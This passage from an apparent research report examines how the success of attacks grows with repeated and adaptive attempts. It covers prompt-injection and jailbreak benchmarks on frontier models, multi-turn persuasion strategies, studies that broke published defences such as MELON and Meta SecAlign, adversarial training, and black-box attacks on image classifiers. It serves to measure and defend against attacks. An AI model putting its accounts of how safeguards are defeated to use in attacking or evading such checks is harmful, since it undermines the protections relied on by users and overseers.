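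The Opus 5 figures alone are weak evidence. They are rounded, and a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% within 15 attempts even if all the scenarios were equally hard. The number of successes may also be tiny, since 0.2% of 1,130 attacks is about two. Sol's gap between 20.0% and 37.6% is far too large for rounding to explain. The gap also widens with more attempts. In older Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder, the success rate would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100 if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%.

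How much a longer attack could achieve depends heavily on how the weakness is distributed. If each attempt against Opus 5 had the same 0.2% chance of success in every scenario, 1,000 independent attempts per scenario would break about 86% of the scenarios. If the whole weakness lay in one scenario, the same attack would break only that one, or 3.6% of the total.

Two other tests in the Opus 5 card show that the average success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In both, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario, and the model had no added safeguards. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts succeeded (about 15 of 2,800), all in one of the 14 scenarios. When it worked on code, 0.56% succeeded, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt in a test had the same, independent chance of success, the attacker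 would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios and 27 of the 40.

### How far the 2026 figures can be trusted

The 78% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is for jailbreaks with up to 10,000 attempts, and the 2.0% figure for Opus 5 is for prompt injections with 15, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. A fairer comparison is between Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that in a graphical interface, without safeguards, attackers got past Opus 4.6 on one attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. The 78.6% equals 11 scenarios out of 14, so it probably comes from the same set in which Opus 5 later failed only once. That is a large improvement in a few months, even if the automated attacker changed in the meantime.

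The 2.0% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve, because the competitors wrote their attacks against earlier models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also points out that its 200-attempt tests favour attackers, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact set-up and would risk detection with every attempt.

However, live attackers did not do much better. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a one-week contest in which experts attacked models without knowing which ones they were. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time on both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% on GPT-5.5 and 6.66% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates may be somewhat low, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, with no similar limit on failed attacks.

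Rankings of models also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. But when professional attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 web-browsing scenarios, again without safeguards, they succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 and nine against Sonnet 5. OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks on Luna had the lowest success rate per attempt, at 2.94%, and attacks on Sol the highest, at 3.77%. These rates are close enough that small differences between the tests could reorder them, but Gray Swan's 15-attempt figures for the same models differ by a factor of two.

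Comparisons over time are also becoming harder, because developers increasingly test combinations of models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its prompt-injection tests to match what users of its products will encounter. If a classifier blocks a request to the newer model, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts had succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and, as The Decoder reports, 2.8% of the time against the original Fable 5. A blocked request could therefore go to a model that is easier to attack.

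## How much more does an attacker gain by learning from each refusal?

Each attempt in the Best-of-N jailbreaking experiments was independent of the replies to earlier ones. An attacker who studies the replies can make each attempt more likely to succeed than the one before. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is then estimated from first attempts alone, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N underestimates the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts.

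When the chance of success changes from attempt to attempt, the formula becomes

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. If the chance stays at 1%, 15 attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by a fifth, it reaches about 13% on the 15th attempt, and the chance of at least one success is 53%.

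### How an answer narrows the search

Suppose a bank's software blocks any transfer above a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, and a thief wants to find the limit. The thief tries $500. If the transfer goes through, the limit is at least $500, and if it doesn't, the limit is lower. Either result rules out about half of the possibilities, and each further attempt in the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of what is left. Ten attempts are always enough, because ten halvings can separate 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities.

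The thief needs only accept-or-reject answers because amounts of money have an order. If $500 is too much, so is every larger amount. Prompts have no such order, so a refusal of one wording doesn't rule out half of the others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that with only a yes or no, their automated search would be reduced to nearly random guessing. They therefore gave the search the text of each reply and had another language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

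An attacker who can't read the replies may still learn from partial successes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which teams sent emails with hidden instructions to a simulated email assistant. The teams never saw what the assistant wrote, but they learned whether it had retrieved each email, whether the email had escaped detection, and whether the assistant had then sent the right message to the right address. Together, these yes-or-no answers let a team tell a near miss from a complete failure. A real attacker would rarely get such detailed feedback.

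### What the attacker's memory is worth

When an attack covers many targets, learning raises the success rate, but the easy targets tend to be breached early, which lowers the rate among those that remain. Both effects seem to have shaped the results of *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), which set language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to make it reveal the password. In another, the defender decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes the rebuttal for a paper whose scores are too low for acceptance.

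The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see its earlier attempts, the replies and some feedback from the scoring program. The defender started a new session each time and remembered nothing from earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether. The attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4 on the first attempt, and beat Gemini 1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, they had won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

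The table combines results for the three defenders. The last column shows roughly how likely each attempt since the previous row was to win a battle that the attacker had not yet won.

| Attempts allowed | Battles won, out of 945 | Share won | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 0.5% |

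Retrying with a fixed chance of success against each target can't explain the rise from 0.3% to 1.7%, because the average can only fall as the easier targets are beaten and drop out. The later fall probably happened because the remaining battles were harder. If every attempt had had a 0.3% chance of success, the attackers would have won about 4.7% of the battles within 15 attempts, less than half the share they actually won. This comparison is rough, since the 0.3% is based on three successes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, ready-made attacks did worse over 15 attempts than the simple formula predicted.

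The attackers might have done badly at first just because they opened with mild requests. To isolate the effect of memory, Jain and colleagues ran some of the battles with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies to them. It had the same 15 attempts and won none of 36 battles, compared with 13 of 36 for the attacker with a memory.

This is the cleanest evidence that learning helps, but the experiment was small. The true success rate of the attacker that couldn't see its past failures could still be almost 10%. Two of the 13 wins are also debatable, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The benefit also depended on the attacking model, since seeing past failures is of little use to a model that can't work out what to change. Opus won 11 of its 18 battles, while GPT-5.4 won only two of its 18.

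Much of what an attacker learns applies only to the model it has been attacking. Jain and colleagues resent the series of inputs from 62 successful battles, unchanged. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. An attacker therefore benefits from practising on a private account with the same model as the target. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 were a large exception, as they also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

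### When the model remembers too

In an ordinary chat, the model can also see the earlier messages, so the attacker can use them to build up a misleading context, but the model may become suspicious. Jain and colleagues compared defenders with and without memory of earlier attempts in three scenarios, with Opus as the attacker. Opus won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that forgot each attempt and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered. It did no better when told that it was in a continuing conversation, winning only eight of 54.

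Persuading a model over several turns is therefore a different kind of attack from retrying independently, and the success rates of the two aren't interchangeable. The distinction matters for a widely reported Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks in longer conversations. The conversational attacks used five strategies: playing a role, exploiting ambiguity, reframing a refusal, splitting up a request and escalating gradually (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

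The table shows some of the results. The single-prompt rates for Grok and Nova come from SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Model | Success rate, single prompt | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most models did worse in conversation, but all three of Amazon's Nova models did better, and Nova Lite's rate fell by 35 percentage points. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered its rate in conversation by 45 points.

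Conley and Chang's conversation figures measure the share of attacks that succeeded, with an average of nearly five attacks per conversation, so they can fall below the single-prompt figures. An ordinary ASR@N on the same targets could not fall this way, because the first attempt is one of the N and more attempts can never lower the score. Conley and Chang also used a fixed set of prompts for one test and changing conversations for the other. The Nova models may have grown more cautious as a conversation went on, as the defenders with a memory seem to have done, or the single prompts may have exploited their weaknesses better. The study can't separate these explanations, and Conley and Chang don't claim to identify causes.

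Cisco also sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe without them. The researchers tested the models without the filters and system instructions that a finished product would normally have. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the results are a poor guide to how often an attack on a particular product would succeed.

### Twelve published defences

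Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against skilled, sustained attacks. Attackers' success rates against most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the team got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

They drew on four classes of attack:

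- Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find changes that bring success closer. The researchers used this approach on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. It had 32 sessions of five attempts each for every test item.
- Automated search keeps the most promising attempts and asks a language model to improve them, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
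- Human attackers took part in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Defences that had been effective against fixed lists of attacks often failed almost entirely against the automated search. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching add cues to the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. Fixed attacks got past these two defences as little as 1% of the time, while the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injected instructions, held up better, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

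Circuit breaking, the training method that seemed to change the slope of the Best-of-N curve, also failed against the reinforcement learning attack, which succeeded on every request it tried. Random retries had succeeded on 52% of requests from the same benchmark after 10,000 attempts on each. However, the reinforcement learning attack had better feedback than an ordinary user gets, because its reward depended partly on the probability the model assigned to the harmful text, which chatbots don't normally show.

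These results combine learning from replies with prior knowledge of the defence. Researchers often call attacks that use either one "adaptive", which causes confusion. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "defense-adaptive" if the attacker knows how the defence works and "iterative-adaptive" if the attacker refines it by querying the target.

The experiments on MELON, one of the 12 defences, give some idea of how much prior knowledge helps an attacker. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes any of the same actions, MELON treats them as the result of instructions hidden in the material. Using queries alone, without knowing how MELON works, the automated search got past it in 76% of scenarios. When the attacker had full details of the defence, that rose to 95%.

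People still had some advantages over the automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 scenarios and found that at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the several hundred people had many more chances between them than a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one beat the search, with a success rate of 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

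The success rates above 90% show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is safe. They don't show that every defence will fail, or how well an attacker without the same access would do. The researchers picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and gave the search the target filters' confidence scores. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside material, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems are harder to hijack, but they can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

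### How many attempts success takes

The automated search usually needed far fewer than the 800 queries it was allowed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra defence, the median number of queries before a success was 13. Adding one of seven defences raised the median to between 14 and 46. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it, but with no extra defence the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

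People in the LLMail-Inject contest generally needed more attempts. In its first phase, 292 teams sent about 371,000 emails, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many emails a team had sent before its first success against each of three detectors: a classifier that examined the text; TaskTracker, which looked inside the model for signs that the email had changed its task; and a language model acting as a judge.

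| Detector | Average attempts before first success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 |

The standard deviations, which measure how widely the teams varied, are very large. If every attempt by every team had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier it is nearly five times the average. A few teams that needed far more attempts than the rest can produce a gap this large. If 29 teams out of 30 needed ten attempts each and the last one needed 2,400, the average would be 90 and the standard deviation 429, almost the same as the real figures.

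The first row therefore doesn't mean that a defender can count on 89 safe attempts. In that made-up example, nearly every team gets through in ten attempts. The real distribution may be less extreme, but some teams probably needed very few attempts because they reused an attack that had already worked elsewhere in the contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues averaged over several difficulty levels to reduce this problem, but that doesn't remove it.

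The averages also include only the teams that eventually succeeded, so the ratio of 506 to 89 probably understates the judge's advantage. On the level where teams had to steal a figure from another email, with the assistant running on GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 44% got past TaskTracker and 32% got past the judge. The teams that gave up might have needed thousands more attempts, or might never have succeeded.

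When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the contest unchanged on newer models, the attacks worked 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% of the time against GPT-5. Jain and colleagues found less transfer between models, although the tasks and scoring were different. An attacker may be able to skip much of the search by starting from what others have learned.

### Can training make a model resist guided search?

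He et al. tried to build an agent that could resist an attacker that keeps learning. Their system, PIPETTE, uses one model to generate prompt injections, then trains the agent on those that work. It rewards the attacking model for finding new strategies, because automated attackers tend to repeat what has already worked.

That tendency can make a larger collection of successful attacks less useful for training. He and colleagues compared two earlier attack generators on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. One produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. After the model was trained on the larger collection, new attacks still succeeded in up to 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after training on the smaller one. The larger collection apparently contained many versions of the same few tricks.

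PIPETTE did better when researchers tested it against two guided searches, with about 250 attempts per case, on 40 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Simple attacks had already succeeded in all 40 cases on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. The table gives the results of the more successful search.

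| Model | Before PIPETTE training | After PIPETTE training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The training made a large difference and left the agents about as good at their ordinary tasks. Guided search still found weaknesses that fixed attacks mostly missed. On the trained Llama model, fixed attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time on average, while the search broke one of the 40 cases (2.5%). The two rates come from different sets of cases, so they don't measure exactly how much the search gained. The 10% for GPT-OSS-20B also comes from only 40 cases, so the true rate for cases of this kind could plausibly be from 4% to 23%.

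It is too early to conclude that PIPETTE solved a problem that defeated the 12 earlier defences. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. When He and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B, their search broke 12.5% of cases, but Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% on a larger model with the same type of training. The models and cases differed, but so wide a gap suggests that the attacker's strength matters a great deal. The searches against PIPETTE also had no instructions for exploiting its design, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a bigger budget might succeed more often.

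An attacker with a large budget can still miss a weakness by trying the wrong techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that an attacker with 150 attempts and a free choice of techniques broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but broke 64% when the researchers restricted it to a single technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique every time, so many of its failures were due to a poor search rather than a sound defence.

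## What did attacks on image classifiers show first?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers attacking image classifiers discovered much of what later studies found in chatbots. An attacker who could only send pictures and read the classifier's answers could usually find a picture it mislabelled eventually. Many published defences only made such pictures seem harder to find than they were.

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and reports the label with the highest one. The attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a version that gets a wrong label but looks almost the same to a person. The attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or want a particular one (a targeted attack). Many experiments limit how much each pixel value may change. A common limit is 0.05, or 5% of the range from dark to bright, about 13 of the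 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Suppose F(x) is the classifier's score for the target label on picture x. The attacker wants to know which small changes raise F. Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate this directly, as a gradient, which is a list of slopes with one entry for each pixel value. Someone without the parameters can estimate each slope from two queries:

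∂F/∂x_i ≈ [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and e_i changes only pixel value i. This is a finite-difference estimate. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating the whole gradient this way takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made this affordable by changing all the pixels at once, in random directions:

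gradient ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ u_j · [F(x + σu_j) − F(x − σu_j)].

Here u_1 to u_n are the random directions and σ sets the size of the change. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and directions that raise the score a lot get more weight in the sum. The estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs to raise the score on average.

They tested targeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with the 0.05 limit and a random target label for each picture. They used 1,000 pictures for the first two rows of the table and 100 for the last.

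| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

With the scores hidden, the attack took more than 200 times as many queries, but it still worked on nine pictures in ten. To replace the missing score, Ilyas and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a picture and counted how many got the target label. The more easily a picture qualifies for the label, the more of its altered copies also get it, so the share that do can serve as a score. The attacker can calculate this share from yes-or-no answers alone.

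The method also worked on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for only some of its labels. When the limit on changes to the image was twice the usual size, the service gave a photograph of skiers the top label "dog". Attacks were fairly cheap if the attacker had scores. Another company, Clarifai, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack in the table would cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the label.

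### Searching with nothing but a label

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) reached the same result with a different method, the Boundary Attack. It starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The picture ends up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the border where the label changes, and as close to the original as the search can bring it.

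An attack of this kind starts with a picture that the classifier already mislabels, then uses queries to make it look more like the original. Its success rate after N queries therefore depends on how small a difference from the original the experimenter requires.

On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack took an average of about 1.2 million queries per picture to finish, across 20 pictures. The final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. The pictures became convincing much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise a cat that the model still labelled a Dalmatian.

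The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use them. Their attack first finds the boundary by repeated halving, much as the thief in the earlier example finds the bank's secret limit. It can do this because any two pictures of the same size can be blended in any proportion. At the boundary, it tries small random changes in B directions and estimates the gradient's direction as

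(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where δ is the size of the change and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. This is the earlier formula with plus or minus one in place of the scores. It works only near the boundary, because further away every small change gets the same answer. The attack then takes a step in the estimated direction and starts another round.

The table shows how close the two attacks came to the original photograph on ResNet-50. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 2.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255.

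| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump found misclassified images closer to the originals than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Making the classifier output a chosen label remained much harder than making it output any wrong label.

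### How far the cost fell

Attacks that use scores became cheaper too. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up on estimating gradients. Their method recolours a randomly placed square of the picture, keeps the change if the score moves the right way, and tries another square. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with the usual 0.05 limit, it succeeded on 99.7% of pictures and needed 197 queries on average. An earlier method that some of the same researchers as in the 2018 experiments had developed needed 957 and failed more often. (The figure of 11,550 above isn't comparable, because it comes from targeted attacks.)

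Square Attack's median on Inception v3 was only 24 queries, though its average was 197. If every query on every picture had the same chance of success, an average of 197 would imply a median of about 137. The comparison is rough because a guided search doesn't have a fixed chance of success, but it suggests that a few pictures were far harder than the rest, as a few harmful requests were for chatbots. On VGG-16, an older classifier, the median was one query, so the random stripes the attack starts with were enough for at least half of the pictures on which it succeeded.

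Rate limits on queries did little to slow such attacks. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes and 2.7 million would take only 25 hours. They also noted that a service might detect a stream of similar pictures.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries that label-only attacks need. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that most queries away from the boundary give the attacker no information, because the label changes only at the boundary. Ray search instead measures how far a picture must move in one direction before its label changes, then looks for a direction where that distance is shorter. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) helps choose directions by using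 substitute models that the attacker can inspect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) allows the attacker to see only the top label, and *GuidedRay* (2026) applies the approach to targeted attacks.

### Defences that failed a second test

Many defences from this period seemed strong because their designers had tested them with gradient attacks, and the defences happened to make gradients useless. Researchers call this gradient masking.

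Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the outputs of a first, in a way that pushes the second network's probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. Small changes to a picture then barely move the probabilities, so the gradients are too small for a gradient attack to use. In early tests, the success rate of such attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But pictures were still about as close to the boundary between labels as before. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled distilled networks with changes fairly similar in size to those that fooled ordinary ones.

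In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, concludes that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the gradient differed on every run, or used such long calculations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the random ones. They got past six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

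The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training a model on altered pictures with their correct labels. Under attack, the stronger one labelled only 47% of pictures correctly from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, though such attacks can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero.

Two years later Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry repeated the exercise with 13 newer defences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and got past all of them. By then researchers knew to design attacks for the particular defence, and the designers of these 13 had tried, but their attacks were often incomplete or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. One defence made the classifier's output so erratic that its slopes were useless to an attacker. The team recovered a usable direction by averaging over many small random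 changes to the picture, much as a black-box attacker does. Carlini later worked on the study by Nasr and colleagues, which followed the same plan and broke most of the 12 language-model defences it tested.

Adversarial training has withstood some very persistent attacks, so these studies don't prove that every defence will fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per picture, with up to 20,000 queries each time, on an adversarially trained model that recognises handwritten digits. The model still got 88.25% of the digits right, almost the same as under the best attack with full access to the model.

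But that training had prepared the model for attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. When the researchers instead limited the total distance between the original and altered images, a single run of Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 2.4%. One run of a standard gradient attack left the accuracy at 69.2%, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model was fairly safe. Even 100 runs of the gradient attack from random starting points left the accuracy at 36.0%.

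### Does randomness help the defender?

A guided search depends on comparing answers, so an obvious defence is to add randomness to them. A classifier might resize each picture by a random amount before labelling it, or add noise to the scores. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues expected randomness to severely hinder attacks that estimate gradients from scores.

An attacker can remove much of this noise by averaging repeated answers. If the noise in one answer has standard deviation s, the average of m independent answers to the same picture has standard deviation s/√m. Suppose a change raises the true score by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single query reveals almost nothing about the change. If the attacker submits the old and new versions 2,500 times each, the noise in each average falls to 0.002 and the improvement is easy to see. That is a lot of queries, but a real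 attack may need far fewer, because a gradient estimate already averages over many queries.

Athalye and colleagues used the same idea with full access to the model. Instead of following the slope from one random draw, they followed the average slope over many:

∇E[F(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇F(t_k(x)),

where t_1 to t_m are random draws of whatever the defence does to the picture. This found changes that worked for most draws, and it reduced accuracy to zero on one defence that randomly resized and padded pictures and on another that randomly switched off parts of the network.

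The attacker may not even need a change that works for most draws. If a random defence catches a certain altered picture 95% of the time, submitting it 14 times gives about an even chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic defence that rejected the picture once would reject it every time, so adding randomness can make retries useful when they weren't before. One success is enough to upload a banned picture, but an attacker who wants a car's camera to misread a road sign has to succeed in frame after frame.

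Two papers from 2026 differ on how much attackers gain by repeating queries. Both concern attackers who copy a classifier by training another model on its answers. A copy can help them fool the original because they can study it without restriction. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, claim without testing it that repetition can undo any defence that draws new randomness for each query. Their own defence distorts the scores in a way that depends only on the picture, so repeating a query returns the same answer.

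Shen, Cheng and colleagues had considered the problem a few months earlier in *CREDIT* (2026). Their defence adds random noise to the model's internal summary of each input, to help the model's owner recognise a copy later. They argue that repetition works against an attacker with a fixed number of queries, because it leaves fewer for new inputs. When the attacker sent each input once, the copy was 73% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 51% with two queries per input and half as many inputs, and to 17% with ten queries per input.

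Both claims can be true, because repetition removes noise from each answer but a good copy requires answers about many different inputs. However, the experiment shows little about how well averaging works. The noise was mild, lowering a defended ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one percentage point, so averaging had little to remove. Shen and colleagues also don't report whether averaging made copies harder to recognise, although the noise is meant to make them recognisable. An attacker with ten times the budget could send every input ten times and still cover as many different inputs.

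The budget argument is even weaker when the attacker only wants to get one picture past a classifier, because the attacker doesn't need variety. The defence in *ADS-C* also wouldn't hinder a label-only search for that picture. In its standard form, the defence never changes the top label, so attacks like HopSkipJump would get the same labels as from an undefended classifier.

### Guarantees that retrying can't weaken

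Some defences come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given picture. If the proof holds, the per-attempt success rate p is exactly zero for changes below that size, so neither fresh retries nor a guided search limited to such changes can succeed. No amount of testing could establish that p is exactly zero.

The best-known method, randomised smoothing, turns noise into a guarantee by taking a vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and reports the most common label. If that label wins a share q of the votes, with q above one half, it remains the winner for every picture within distance

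R = σ · Φ^(−1)(q),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 84%, R is about 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old and new clouds overlap and the vote can't shift by much.

The guarantee applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system can only sample some of them. Cohen and colleagues' procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, and keeps the chance of a wrong answer below a chosen limit. If that limit is 0.1% per query, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 independent retries could be as high as 63%. This risk matters only near the edge of the region. If the right label's true share of the vote is 60% and the system counts 1,000 votes, the chance that the wrong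 label wins is less than one in a billion.

The larger weakness is that the certificates cover very little. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label on only 49% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each pixel's values by about a third of one brightness step. Some Square Attack experiments allowed a distance of 5. A certificate for small pixel changes also doesn't protect against a rotated picture or a completely different one, and an attacker who can choose the picture can look for one without a certificate.

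### How far the comparison with language models holds

Image attacks rely on inputs that can vary almost continuously. An attacker can mix 70% of one photograph with 30% of another, or brighten a pixel slightly, and these small steps make it possible to estimate slopes and find the boundary by halving. Text consists of separate symbols, and no prompt lies 30% of the way between two others, so yes-or-no answers guide a search over images much better than a search over prompts. Certificates are also less useful for text, because an attacker can make the same request in entirely different words.

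Image attacks and jailbreaks also have different goals. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds with any of 999 wrong labels, and the attacker can tell at once whether it has worked. A jailbreak is more like a targeted attack because it has to produce a particular kind of content that is correct and complete enough to use. The attacker also needs some way to judge the answer. Query counts for untargeted image attacks are therefore a poor guide to how many prompts a jailbreak needs.

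A chatbot's replies vary randomly, so a prompt that usually fails may succeed if an attacker keeps resubmitting it. A randomised defence helps an attacker in much the same way. Resubmitting the same picture to an ordinary classifier doesn't help, because the output is the same each time.

Of the work on image classifiers, the experience of testing defences applies best to generative AI. In both fields, defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks often failed when researchers designed an attack for them, and hiding scores or adding noise made attacks harder without removing the weakness. The search methods carry over better to voice checks and deepfake detectors than to chatbots, because sound and video can vary almost continuously and the attacker wants one particular wrong verdict.

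## Can a voice check withstand several tries with synthetic speech?

A voice login usually combines a speaker verifier, which compares the caller's speech with the stored voiceprint, and a spoofing countermeasure, which checks for deepfakes.

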